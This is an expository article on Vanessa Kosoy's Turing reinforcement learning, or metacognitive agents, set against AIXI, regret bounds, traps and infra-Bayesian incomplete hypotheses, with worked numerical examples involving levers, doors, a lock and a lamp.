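# Turing reinforcement learning: agents that run programs and learn about computation

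## Background: learning agents, AIXI and regret

Turing reinforcement learning is the study of learning agents that can act on the world and also have a computer run programs and observe the results. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, proposed it in 2019 and later renamed such agents metacognitive agents. Much of the theory exists only as sketches in forum posts, but it builds on more settled work in reinforcement learning, AIXI and infra-Bayesianism. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to behave in an unknown environment. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose environment is too complicated for them to describe in full.

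### Actions, observations and rewards

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter defines an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent performs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's task is to maximize the sum of its rewards.

The history is the record of everything that has passed between the agent and the environment so far. A policy assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every possible history. An environment assigns probabilities over the agent's next observation to every history and next action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every course of events, and therefore the policy's expected reward.

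*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a primer from 2025, illustrates this with a bird that faces three levers. Each lever releases seeds with a fixed probability, which the bird does not know. If the bird always steps on the lever that has done best so far, it may never discover a better one, but if it keeps trying levers at random, it misses out on seeds. Problems like this, in which the result of an action depends only on that action, are called bandits. In general, environments can have memory. For instance, a lever might be certain to release seeds only if the bird did not step on it the time before.

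In ordinary Bayesian theory, a hypothesis is a complete candidate for the environment, meaning that it assigns a probability to every observation after every history. The agent starts with a prior, which is a set of weights on its hypotheses before any evidence. After each observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose the bird thinks a lever is equally likely to release seeds eight times in ten or three times in ten. It steps on the lever and gets seeds. The weights 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.4 and 0.15, and after rescaling, the eight-in-ten hypothesis has a probability of about 73%. If the bird steps on it again and gets nothing, that probability falls to about 43%.

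A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected reward, averaged over the prior. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because it specifies what the agent will do after every possible discovery, so the average includes the value of finding things out.

### AIXI

All this leaves open which hypotheses the agent should consider and how much weight each should have. Hutter adapted an answer from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Every computer program that reads actions and writes observations and rewards counts as a hypothesis, and a program that is $\ell$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$. Each additional bit halves the weight. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer simple explanations, and AIXI is the agent that acts Bayes-optimally under this prior. In the cycle numbered $k$ it takes the action

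$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\;\max_{p}\;\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,V^{pq}_{k:m}$$

The sum runs over every program $q$ that, given the agent's past actions, reproduces the past observations and rewards exactly. Here $p$ is a policy that agrees with the agent's past actions and takes action $a$ next. $V^{pq}_{k:m}$ is the total reward from cycle $k$ to cycle $m$, the last cycle the agent plans for, when policy $p$ interacts with program $q$. The agent updates by dropping programs that conflict with the history from the sum, while the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

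In a toy case with two programs, one is 3 bits long and has weight 1/8, and the other is 5 bits long and has weight 1/32, so the agent considers the 3-bit program four times as likely. The agent can press a left or a right button, once. If the 3-bit program is the true environment, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. If the 5-bit program is true, the left button gives nothing and the right button gives 3. Multiplying each reward by its program's weight gives left a score of 1/8, or 0.125, and right a score of 3/32, or about 0.094, so the agent presses left. If the reward of 3 were 5 instead, right would score about 0.156 and the agent would press right, although it would still think the 5-bit program unlikely. If the outcome contradicts one program, the other has all the weight from then on.

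AIXI weighs infinitely many programs, which makes it impossible to compute. As Kosoy explained in an interview with Will Petillo, some programs run forever without producing an output, and no algorithm can separate these from the rest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound of a formal measure of intelligence, and identifies the incomputability of both the agent and the measure as the central problem. Hutter's paper includes a computable variant that limits program length and running time.

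AIXI is defined without limits on computation, and by construction no agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. Hutter also reports that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. He expected AIXI to be universally optimal too, but presented this as a claim that needed support. Neither maximal expected reward nor Pareto optimality implies that AIXI does well in the particular environment it is in.

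### Regret and traps

Learning theorists measure performance in a particular environment by regret: the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for that environment. For a bandit, Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, writes it as

$$\text{Regret}(N)=N\cdot E^{*}-\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1+r_2+\dots+r_N\,]$$

where $N$ is the number of rounds, $E^{*}$ the expected reward of the best action and $r_1,\dots,r_N$ the rewards the agent receives. A regret bound is a theorem which states that some policy keeps its regret below a certain function of $N$ in every environment of a given class, without being told which of them is the true one. The bound is useful if it grows more slowly than $N$. The average loss per round then shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the agent does about as well as somebody who knew the environment from the start.

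A standard algorithm for bandits, UCB (upper confidence bound), has such a guarantee. It adds a bonus to each action's average reward so far, larger the less often the agent has tried the action, and takes the action with the highest total. The agent picks a poor action only when some total is wrong, and trying an action whose total is too high tends to lower that total, so this cannot happen very often. With $A$ actions and rewards between −1 and +1, the regret of UCB is at most $8\sqrt{A\,N\ln N}+3A$. For the bird's three levers, this allows an average loss per round of up to 0.42 over ten thousand rounds and 0.05 over a million. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, since for every policy there is some bandit on which its regret reaches $\tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt{A\,N}$.

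Kosoy considers guarantees of this kind important. In her overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she proposes that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. Under this definition, a regret bound describes which facts an agent can learn and how fast. She argues that a Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over an ensemble of possible universes, but that we only ever observe one.

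No useful regret bound exists for AIXI, as an example with two doors proves. The agent must take one of the doors, which then locks behind it for ever. One door leads to a room with a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to a room with a reward of 0. The good room is on the left in one possible environment and on the right in the other. For any policy, let $p$ be the probability that it takes the left door. Its expected regret after $N$ rounds is $(1-p)N$ if the good room is on the left and $pN$ if it is on the right. These add up to $N$, so at least one of them is $N/2$ or more. In that environment the agent loses an average of at least half a unit of reward per round, however long it lives.

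Hutter himself gave this example, which he called HeavenHell, to show what we cannot expect of AIXI. Bayesian updating does not help here. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* supposes that the agent gives one environment a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. The Bayes-optimal policy is to take the door that is good with probability 0.6. Once the agent sees the room, it knows for certain which environment it is in, but if it chose wrongly, it cannot use this knowledge because the door is locked. If the doors stayed unlocked, the agent would lose only a round or two to the same mistake.

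A trap is an irreversible change after which the agent can no longer reach good reward. AIXI's hypotheses cover all computable environments, including both versions of the two doors, so the missing bound is due to the class of hypotheses rather than a defect in AIXI's reasoning. A theorem in the primer supports this conclusion. A class of environments is learnable if there are policies whose regret tends to zero in every one of them as the agent comes to care about an ever longer future (with total reward scaled to lie between zero and one). If a countable class is learnable, then Bayes-optimal policies learn it too, provided the prior gives every member nonzero weight.

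Most of learning theory assumes that there are no traps. Kosoy objects that this is plainly false, since jumping off a cliff is often irreversible, though without the assumption even approximating the best plan is computationally hard. Learning can also be slow when there are no traps. Her second example is a terminal that gives a reward only once the agent has typed the right password, and that returns the agent to the start after every wrong attempt. No mistake is irreversible, but a 20-bit password has 1,048,576 possible values, and whatever order the agent tries them in, some password will make it fail 1,048,575 times. Yet describing this environment takes only about 20 bits more than describing the terminal without its password. An environment can therefore be slow to learn even if it is simple, and so favored by AIXI's prior.

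### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

In the examples so far, the true environment was always one of the agent's hypotheses, even when this didn't help the agent. Learning theorists call such problems realizable. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that realizability is often an unrealistic assumption for agents in the physical world. Any family of hypotheses that contained an exact description of the world would be intractably large, because the world is far more computationally complex than the agent. The problem is worse when the world contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. AIXI has unlimited computing power, but its hypotheses still exclude any world that contains another AIXI, because such a world is not computable.

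A Bayesian learner can become confident in a false hypothesis when the truth is not among those it considers. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses about a coin, initially equally likely: that it lands heads 20% of the time, and that it lands heads 90% of the time. The coin is in fact fair. After a hundred tosses with fifty heads, the learner gives odds of about three trillion to one in favor of the 20% hypothesis. It will pay 75 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar on tails, and lose 25 cents on average each time. More data only makes it more confident. Theorems ensure that a Bayesian's predictions converge to what actually happens when the truth is among its hypotheses, but Kosoy told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that there are in general no guarantees otherwise.

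One established remedy, agnostic learning, makes no assumptions about the environment and guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the best strategy in a given class. It works in simple settings. In reinforcement learning, however, it usually needs too much data to be practical, according to the survey of earlier results in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026).

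Infra-Bayesianism allows incomplete hypotheses, which specify some regularities of the environment and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example in the conversation with Filan is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is zero and the odd-numbered bits can be anything, even a sequence no computer could generate. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too, and will probably get them wrong. An incomplete hypothesis can leave them unspecified, and an agent using it can still win every bet on an even bit.

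Formally, such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions: all those that have the regularity in question. (The set has to be closed and convex, so that it contains every mixture of its members; specialists call it a credal set.) Since a set gives no single expected reward for an action, the agent needs another way to choose, and infra-Bayesianism uses the maximin rule. The agent works out the expected reward of each action under the least favourable distribution in the set, and takes the action for which this number is highest:

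$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\min_{\nu\in\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\,[\,r(a)\,]$$

Here $\kappa$ is the set, $\nu$ a distribution in it and $r(a)$ the reward from action $a$.

Suppose the agent knows only that a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7. It can choose a ticket that pays $100 on heads or a sure payment of $45. The ticket's expected value lies between $40 and $70. Under the maximin rule, the agent values the ticket at $40, so it takes the sure payment. If the sure payment were only $35, it would take the ticket. A Bayesian agent has to settle on a single probability first. If it spreads the weight evenly between 0.4 and 0.7, that probability is 0.55, so it values the ticket at $55 and prefers it in both cases.

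A ticket that pays $100 on tails is worth $30 by the same rule, because the probability of tails may be as low as 0.3. Priced separately, the two tickets are worth $70 in total, although someone who held both would receive exactly $100. No single probability could produce these prices. People do price bets this way, however. Kosoy cites the Ellsberg paradox, in which subjects pay less for a bet on an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls than for the same bet on an urn they know to be half red and half black. She also points out that an agent that prices bets this way can gain by randomising. If our agent may choose either ticket and tosses a separate fair coin to decide, its expected payment is $50 whatever the bias of the first coin, which is more than the sure $45.

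The agent can learn incomplete hypotheses much as a Bayesian learns complete ones. It holds a prior over sets of distributions and assumes the worst case within each set. If it only updates every distribution in a set by Bayes' rule, it may later abandon a plan it had judged best, because the plan hedged between outcomes and one of them has since been ruled out. Kosoy and Appel therefore use somewhat more general objects than sets of distributions, which also record the reward at stake in the outcomes that did not occur. When every set has a single member, the theory reduces to ordinary Bayesianism.

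Regret also needs a new benchmark, which is the reward an agent could guarantee itself if it knew the true hypothesis but not how nature will fill in what the hypothesis leaves open. For example, an agent might repeatedly choose between the coin and the sure $45, with only the heads ticket on offer, while nature may pick a new bias within the interval each time. If the interval is 0.4 to 0.7, the benchmark is $45 a round. If it is 0.6 to 0.9, the benchmark is $60, and an agent with a good regret bound must eventually average at least about that much, even though nobody told it which interval is true. Several hypotheses can be true at once. A coin whose bias stays at 0.65 satisfies both, and Appel and Kosoy note that the agent then has to meet the benchmark of the more favourable one.

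This standard is weaker than ordinary regret, as Kosoy concedes, because the agent does not have to match the best response to what nature actually does, but it allows theorems to be proved. Her thesis proves a regret bound that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds for a class of bandits with incomplete hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a far more general framework, which covers reinforcement learning in short episodes with a finite number of states, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case of the bandit problem and showed that several slight generalisations of that case are NP-hard, which makes efficient algorithms for them very unlikely to exist. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement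 Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It handles only problems in which the environment has no changing state.

In all of these settings the agent gets a fresh start each round or each episode, so no mistake is permanent. Allowing incomplete hypotheses does not by itself solve the problem of traps, because a complete hypothesis is still allowed, as a set with one member. Each of the two-door environments is a hypothesis of this kind, so the argument that some regret must reach $N/2$ still applies.

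### The learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy pursues these questions as part of her learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme she first described in 2018 that aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Her motive is AI safety. With such a theory, one could try to prove that a particular design pursues the goals its users intend. The remaining doubt would then be about the proof's assumptions instead of a long chain of informal steps.

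*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts from AIXI and what it lacks. Real agents have limited computing resources, while AIXI is not computable. It has no guarantees for particular environments, for the reasons given above: traps, passwords and worlds outside the class of hypotheses. Its goals concern only what it observes, whereas a person can care about how many people suffer from malaria without observing any of them. AIXI is also a Cartesian agent, meaning that the theory treats it as separate from its environment and connected to it only by actions and observations. It judges the simplicity of a hypothesis by how short a program can generate those observations. Physicists look for simple equations about particles and fields, but equations for the colours that fall on one person's retina would be very complicated even if the underlying physics were simple. Kosoy also wants a theory for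 recognising which systems are agents and what their goals are, whereas AIXI only describes an ideal agent.

Infra-Bayesianism is her response to worlds that no complete hypothesis describes. In the interview with Petillo, she names both it and metacognitive agents among the ideas meant to supply what AIXI is missing.

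## The set-up: an agent connected to a computer

A metacognitive agent doesn't know what most of the programs it can run will output, so it needs beliefs about their outputs as well as about the world. The formalism puts both kinds of belief into a single prior.

### Origin and names

Kosoy made her 2019 proposal in a comment on a forum post in which the researcher Abram Demski asked whether sufficiently advanced agents use logic. Demski's intuition was that an agent can learn a great deal by thinking before it acts. Once it understands the rules of chess, for instance, it should be able to find good strategies without playing many real games, limited only by its thinking time. Kosoy doubted that formal logic had much to do with this and suggested a learner that gets the same benefit by running programs. She said the discussion had inspired the idea, which she called "rather half-baked".

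Kosoy's first argument for the idea concerned computing resources. In classical reinforcement learning, their allocation is fixed from the start, because a hypothesis is either in the agent's prior or not. An agent with a computer can decide which programs are worth running, and when. Kosoy expected such an agent to satisfy stronger guarantees than a classical learner with the same resources, but she had not worked out the details.

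She first abbreviated the idea as CSRL, then changed this to TRL, for Turing reinforcement learning, on 19 September 2019. The name refers to the universal Turing machine, an abstract machine that can run any program, because she pictured a reinforcement learner "plugged" into one. She also saw a relation to neural Turing machines, neural networks with an external memory.

By 2023 she had given up this name as well. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains that the term "reinforcement learning" implies learnability, and therefore an environment without traps. She now wanted the theory to cover environments with traps too. The new name, "metacognitive agents", comes from metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), which she describes as a form of self-improvement.

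Little has been written about this framework. In her *video lectures on the learning theoretic agenda*, given in 2024 to researchers in the MATS mentorship programme, Kosoy left out metacognitive agents and mentioned only an older recorded talk. In a later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she wrote that the framework seemed increasingly important but that an in-depth analysis was still pending.

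### Two interfaces

In Hutter's model, the agent performs one action and receives one observation in each cycle. For a metacognitive agent, each of these has two parts:

$$A=A_0\times A_1,\qquad O=O_0\times O_1$$

Here $A_0$ is the set of actions on the world and $O_0$ is the set of observations of it, including rewards. Together they form the external interface. $A_1$ contains the programs the agent can submit to its computer, and $O_1$ contains the outputs it can read. They form the internal interface. A policy now assigns a pair of actions to every history, which records in order what has passed through both interfaces. In her later notes, Kosoy calls the part that learns and decides the core, and the part on the other side of the internal interface the envelope. Someone who watched only the external interface would see the core and envelope as a single agent that sometimes pauses before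 it acts.

In an invented example, not one of Kosoy's, a lock has a display and ten buttons labelled 0 to 9. It shows a number $k$ and waits for the agent to press a button. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it presses the right digit and nothing otherwise. In both cases the lock then shows a new number.

The right digit is $f(k)$, which a short program can compute. Starting from $k$, the program halves the current number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. It then outputs the last digit of the number of steps. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1, which takes eight steps, so $f(6)=8$. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1, so $f(27)=1$. Mathematicians know of no simple formula for the number of steps, so the practical way to find $f(27)$ is to run a program.

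The agent's history with the lock might begin like this. In each cycle, the agent first observes and then acts.

| Cycle | Lock | Computer | Action on the lock | Program submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shows 27 | nothing | waits | $f$ on 27, for at most 50 steps |
| 2 | shows 27 | "unfinished" | waits | $f$ on 27, for at most 200 steps |
| 3 | shows 27 | 1 | presses 1 | none |
| 4 | pays 1, shows 97 | nothing | waits | $f$ on 97, for at most 200 steps |
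| 5 | shows 97 | 8 | presses 8 | none |

Each run has a time limit, because otherwise the agent might wait forever for a program that never stops. Nobody has proved that even the lock's program stops for every starting number, which is a famous open problem called the Collatz conjecture. In cycle 2, the agent learns only that the program needs more than 50 steps when it starts from 27. Kosoy assumes that the agent will never run any program for more than some small finite time.

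Rewards arrive only through the external interface. Kosoy judges the agent by how well it achieves its goals in the external world, so a correct output earns nothing until the agent uses it. Running a program also takes time, which can reduce the reward. Suppose the lock deducts 0.2 for every cycle in which the agent waits. For the number 27, the agent in the table waits twice and ends up with 0.6. If it had pressed a random button immediately, its expected reward would have been 0.1. Waiting is better than guessing if the output arrives within four cycles. If it took five, the deductions would cancel the whole reward, and guessing would be better.

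Submitting a program is one more action, and its value depends on what the agent can do once it has the output. A Bayes-optimal policy accounts for this, just as it accounts for the value of trying an unfamiliar lever, so the agent needs no separate rule for deciding whether to submit a program.

Kosoy speculates that the model may also apply to people, and to conscious reasoning in particular. Part of a person's mental life would then consist of inputs and outputs at the internal interface. A simple example would be doing a sum in one's head before answering a question.

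### Beliefs about what programs output

An agent that knows the definition of $f$ but hasn't run the program doesn't know which button to press. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assigns probability one to everything that follows from what the agent knows, and the value of $f(27)$ follows from the definition of $f$. The agent has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that it could in principle work out from what it already knows. To represent this uncertainty, the agent needs probabilities for the outputs of programs, including outputs that are mathematically impossible.

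In a 2019 comment, Kosoy wrote that the prior should encode that the computer gives consistent answers, so that an agent that runs the same program twice on the same input expects the same output. Without this, the agent might treat a run of $f$ on 27 as one sample from an unknown distribution and want to repeat it a hundred times to be sure. Kosoy added that the prior could also contain some information about what programs mean, but she did not think it could contain anything close to the ability to prove theorems about them if the algorithm was to be even weakly feasible.

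*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives a more precise version, in which the programs are terms of the lambda calculus. This is a minimal programming language made up only of variables, functions and the application of one function to another. Numbers are also represented as functions. To apply a function to an argument, the computer substitutes the argument for the function's variable, and it repeats this until there is no function left to apply.

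Two lambda terms are β-equivalent if substitutions of this kind can turn both into the same term. For instance, the terms for 2 + 2 and 1 + 3 are β-equivalent because both turn into the term for 4. Saying that $f$ outputs 1 on 27 means that the term "$f$ applied to 27" is β-equivalent to the term for 1. So every question about a program's output becomes a question about which terms are equivalent.

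Let $\Lambda$ be the set of all lambda terms. Kosoy defines

$$\Gamma:=2^{\Lambda\times\Lambda}$$

which is the set of all possible relations between lambda terms. Each point $\gamma$ in $\Gamma$ is like a completed answer sheet with one line for every pair of terms, and a yes or a no on each line. Only one sheet, which we can call $\gamma^*$, is correct on every line. On others, the output of $f$ on 27 is 4, or 2 + 2 is not equivalent to 1 + 3. Kosoy calls the members of such a space counterpossible worlds, because most of them describe a mathematics that could not be true. In the Bayesian version, the agent's belief about computations is a probability distribution $\Theta$ over $\Gamma$.

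A sheet contains one answer for each pair of terms, and the agent is uncertain about which sheet is correct, so it never expects an answer to change between runs. Time limits need a little more care, since β-equivalence only concerns the results of programs and not how long they take. However, running a program for 50 steps is itself a computation that always ends, with either an output or the message "unfinished". A lambda term can describe this computation, so every sheet has lines for it too.

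Many of the sheets in $\Gamma$ are absurd. On some of them, a term $t_1$ is equivalent to $t_2$ and $t_2$ is equivalent to $t_3$, but $t_1$ is not equivalent to $t_3$. In her later notes, Kosoy describes a more general space that can exclude such cases. A world in this space assigns a meaning to every program. The programs can be in any language, and their meanings can be single bits or much richer objects. The space contains only assignments that are "weakly consistent".

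For example, three programs that each output a single bit allow eight assignments. If the third program runs the first and reverses its output, four of the eight are inconsistent with its code, and a designer could exclude them. Kosoy leaves open which consistency conditions to impose, if any, but they must be weak enough for the agent to learn efficiently, so they can't rule out every assignment except the true one.

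Finally, the agent needs beliefs about the world that can refer to computations. For every $\gamma$ there is an environment $\mu_\gamma$, which describes how the world would behave if $\gamma$ were correct. For the lock, $\mu_\gamma$ pays 1 if the agent presses the digit that $\gamma$ gives as the output of $f$ on the displayed number, and 0 if it presses another. The probability of the observations in a history $h$, given the agent's actions, is then

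$$\Pr(h)=\mathbb{E}_{\gamma\sim\Theta}\left[\mu_\gamma(h)\right]$$

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes this in words, as an environment that depends on a point of $\Gamma$. The belief is useful only if the environment also includes the computer, so $\mu_\gamma$ must return the output listed in $\gamma$ when the agent submits a program. The same $\gamma$ then determines both what the agent reads from its computer and which button opens the lock, so the agent can learn about one from the other.

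### The lock before and after the program runs

Suppose the agent is certain that the lock's correct digit is $f(k)$, but has never run the program. The lock shows 27. The agent considers all ten digits equally likely as the output, so for each digit $d$, the sheets with $f(27)=d$ have a total probability of 0.1. Its expected reward is 0.1 whichever button it presses.

The agent now runs the program and reads the output 1. The update removes every sheet with a different output, so all the weight is on sheets with $f(27)=1$ and the button labelled 1 has an expected reward of 1. The lock did nothing in the meantime. The agent's expectations about it changed because they referred to the program's output, which the agent now knows.

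More realistically, the agent also has to learn how the lock works. Let there be two hypotheses with probability 0.5 each. According to one, the right digit is $f(k)$. According to the other, the lock draws a new digit at random each time. With the same ten equally likely outputs as before, the agent's prior for the number 27 is:

| | Output of $f$ is 1 | Output of $f$ is another digit |
|---|---|---|
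| The right digit is $f(k)$ | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| The right digit is random | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Suppose the agent presses 1 without running the program, and the lock pays. This was certain to happen in the top left case and impossible in the top right. In the bottom two cases, it had a probability of 0.1. Multiplying by these numbers and rescaling gives:

| | Output of $f$ is 1 | Output of $f$ is another digit |
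|---|---|---|
| The right digit is $f(k)$ | 0.50 | 0 |
| The right digit is random | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The agent's probability that $f$ outputs 1 on 27 has risen from 10% to 55%, so it has learned something about arithmetic from observing a lock. But it has learned nothing about how the lock works. Each row still adds up to 0.5, because the agent had considered a lucky guess equally likely under either hypothesis.

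If the agent then runs the program and reads the output 1, only the left column remains. The probability that the right digit is $f(k)$ rises to 0.50/0.55, or about 91%. Any other output would have reduced it to zero. The order of the two steps doesn't matter, so an agent that runs the program first and then presses 1 also reaches 91%. If the agent then computes the digit 8 for the number 97, presses 8 and receives a second reward, the probability rises to 99%.

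An agent with the same prior but no computer could never tell the two hypotheses apart if it treats the outputs of $f$ on different numbers as independent. Each time the lock shows a new number, the agent guesses, and under both hypotheses its guess is right one time in ten. The agent can state the correct hypothesis from the start, but it can't derive any prediction from it without running the program.

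### Leaving some answers open

In the Bayesian version, the agent must assign probabilities to every set of answers, including answers about programs it will never run. None of its hypotheses can be both complete and correct, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of lambda terms whether they are equivalent, and $\gamma^*$ is therefore uncomputable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the setting inherently nonrealizable for this reason. Kosoy had already proposed in 2019 that the agent use incomplete hypotheses that describe parts of the environment in terms of programs.

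In the infra-Bayesian version, $\Theta$ is a set of distributions over $\Gamma$ rather than a single one. (More exactly, it is an infradistribution, which can also be one of the more general objects that Kosoy and Appel use for updating.) Suppose the agent knows that the right digit is $f(27)$ but leaves the value of $f(27)$ entirely open, so that the set includes every distribution over the ten digits. Under the maximin rule, pressing any particular button is worth 0, because in the worst case $f(27)$ is some other digit. Pressing a button at random is worth 0.1. But if the agent runs the program and presses the digit it outputs, it receives 1 under every distribution in the set, provided the time limit is long enough. The agent can therefore tell that the program is worth running without having any opinion about what the output will be.

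An incomplete hypothesis can also contain mathematical knowledge. Given $2k$, the lock's program halves it to $k$ in the first step and then continues as it would from $k$. The output for $2k$ is therefore always one more than the output for $k$, with 0 following 9. An agent could adopt this regularity as a hypothesis and leave everything else about $f$ open. Once it has found that $f(27)=1$, it can infer that $f(54)=2$ and $f(108)=3$, and open the lock on these numbers without running the program again. The hypothesis is purely mathematical, so the agent can test it on its computer without touching the lock.

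The hypothesis that the right digit is $f(k)$ is a physical hypothesis, and it can also be incomplete. It need not predict which numbers the lock will show, just as the hypothesis about the even-numbered bits did not predict the odd-numbered ones.

Combining the two kinds of hypothesis is harder than in the Bayesian version, where the agent's belief consisted of a distribution over $\Gamma$ and an environment for each $\gamma$. That split loses no generality because, by the disintegration theorem, any joint probability distribution over two things can be split into a distribution over the first and a conditional distribution over the second. In a footnote, Kosoy points out that no such theorem exists for infradistributions. A belief about computations and the world therefore cannot, in general, be split into a belief about computations and a separate belief about the world for each $\gamma$.

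A lamp makes it clear what goes wrong. (This example is again invented.) A certain program outputs either 0 or 1, and the agent, which has not run it, gives each output a probability of one half. The lamp is wired to the computer in one of two ways: it lights up if the output is 1 and stays dark if it is 0, or the other way round. The agent leaves the wiring completely open. If $q$ is the probability of the first wiring, then the probability that the lamp lights up is

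$$\tfrac12\,q+\tfrac12\,(1-q)=\tfrac12$$

This holds for every $q$, so a ticket that pays $100 if the lamp lights up is worth exactly $50.

The agent could split its belief into a distribution over outputs and the lamp's behavior given each output. Each output has probability one half. The lamp lights up with probability $q$ given the output 1 and $1-q$ given the output 0, and either probability could be anything between 0 and 1. If the agent stores these as two separate ranges, it loses the information that the same $q$ occurs in both. The worst case is then a lamp that stays dark whatever the output, although neither wiring allows this. The ticket therefore seems worthless, and the agent would sell it for a dollar.

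The infra-Bayesian agent therefore needs a joint belief about computations and the world. Kosoy uses what she calls a law (in earlier texts, a belief function). A law gives, for every policy the agent might follow, the set of probability distributions over what could happen. For a metacognitive agent it has the form

$$L:\Pi\to\Box\left(\Gamma\times(A\times O)^{\omega}\right)$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies, $(A\times O)^{\omega}$ is the set of endless histories through both interfaces, and $\Box$ stands for closed and convex sets of probability distributions over whatever is in the brackets. In her later notes, Kosoy calls a law of this kind a metalaw. Each distribution in one of these sets covers the outputs of programs and the course of events together. For the lamp, there is one distribution for every value of $q$, so the two halves of the calculation can't come apart.

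The belief about computations, $\Theta$, is the marginal of the law on $\Gamma$, obtained from each distribution by ignoring the history. In the lock and lamp examples, $\Theta$ is the same for every policy, because the agent's choices determine which programs it runs but not what they output.

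## How the agent differs from AIXI

AIXI's definition already uses the outputs of all programs, so AIXI never has to run a program to learn its output, whereas a metacognitive agent has to decide which outputs are worth finding out.

| | AIXI | Metacognitive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where computation happens | In the definition, which takes every program's output as given | On a computer that the agent can use, and in the agent's own learning algorithm |
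| What a hypothesis is | A program that generates all observations and rewards | A belief about program outputs and the world together, which may leave parts of both open |
| Whether the agent can be unsure what a hypothesis predicts | No | Yes, until it knows the outputs to which the hypothesis refers |
| Who decides which programs run | Nobody, since the definition covers all of them | The agent |
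| Resources | Unlimited | Limited, with a short time limit on every run |

### Why AIXI has no use for a computer

Hutter's formula for AIXI's next action depends on the output of every program on the agent's past actions and the rewards each program would produce under every possible policy, and it takes both as given.

Suppose AIXI faces the lock, with the same computer next to it. It has to learn from the lock that the right digit is $f(k)$, but it knows immediately which digit each possible rule gives for 27. Once the rule $f$ has most of the weight, AIXI presses 1 as soon as the lock shows 27. If the lock deducts 0.2 for every cycle of waiting, AIXI receives the full reward of 1, while an agent that waits two cycles for its computer receives 0.6.

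Running the program would not teach AIXI anything. Once AIXI is confident that the computer works, it gives practically all the weight to hypotheses under which the computer will output 1 when it runs $f$ on 27. Seeing that output leaves the relative weights of these hypotheses unchanged, so it can't improve AIXI's next action and isn't worth a deduction of 0.2. AIXI might still use the computer to store a file or send a message, but not to learn mathematics.

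### How uncomputable AIXI is

No real machine could compute AIXI, but some uncomputable functions are easier to approximate than others. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places AIXI on the arithmetical hierarchy, a scale of increasingly difficult problems on which each level requires a machine with an oracle for the halting problem of the level below.

Limit computability is an important boundary on this scale. A function is limit computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the correct value. One can stop the program at any time and use its latest guess, but in general one can't tell how good that guess is. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal agent should be limit computable, because ordinary computers cannot approximate anything above this level.

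Their proof that AIXI is not computable works by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Then a computable environment could run this program alongside the agent. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 in every cycle from the first time the agent does anything else. Since the environment is computable, AIXI's prior gives it a weight $w > 0$.

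In this environment, AIXI receives no reward and gradually learns to expect almost none. But the environment is consistent with every observation so far, so its weight never falls below $w$. If we scale rewards so that receiving 1 in every future cycle is worth 1, AIXI must therefore value a deviation at $w$ or more. Once AIXI expects less than $w$ from continuing as before, it has to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's actions.

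If AIXI plans for an infinite future, it is not even limit computable, at least for some choices of the programming language that defines its prior. One reason Leike and Hutter give is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and no series of estimates, however accurate, can establish that they are tied. Ties do not matter if the agent accepts any action whose value is within a small margin of the best.

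The other reason is that Hutter's definition for an infinite future counts only rewards in histories that go on forever, but some programs stop producing output, as if the world had ended. In an example by Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends. The other gives a tiny reward, and the world continues forever without further rewards. Under Hutter's definition, the agent chooses the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter changed the definition to count every reward the agent receives before the world ends. They then proved that a limit-computable policy can get arbitrarily close to the maximum expected reward.

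AIXI is uncomputable because of its hypotheses, not because planning is uncomputable in general. If the agent already knew the true environment, and that environment was computable and never ended, an ordinary program could compute a policy arbitrarily close to optimal.

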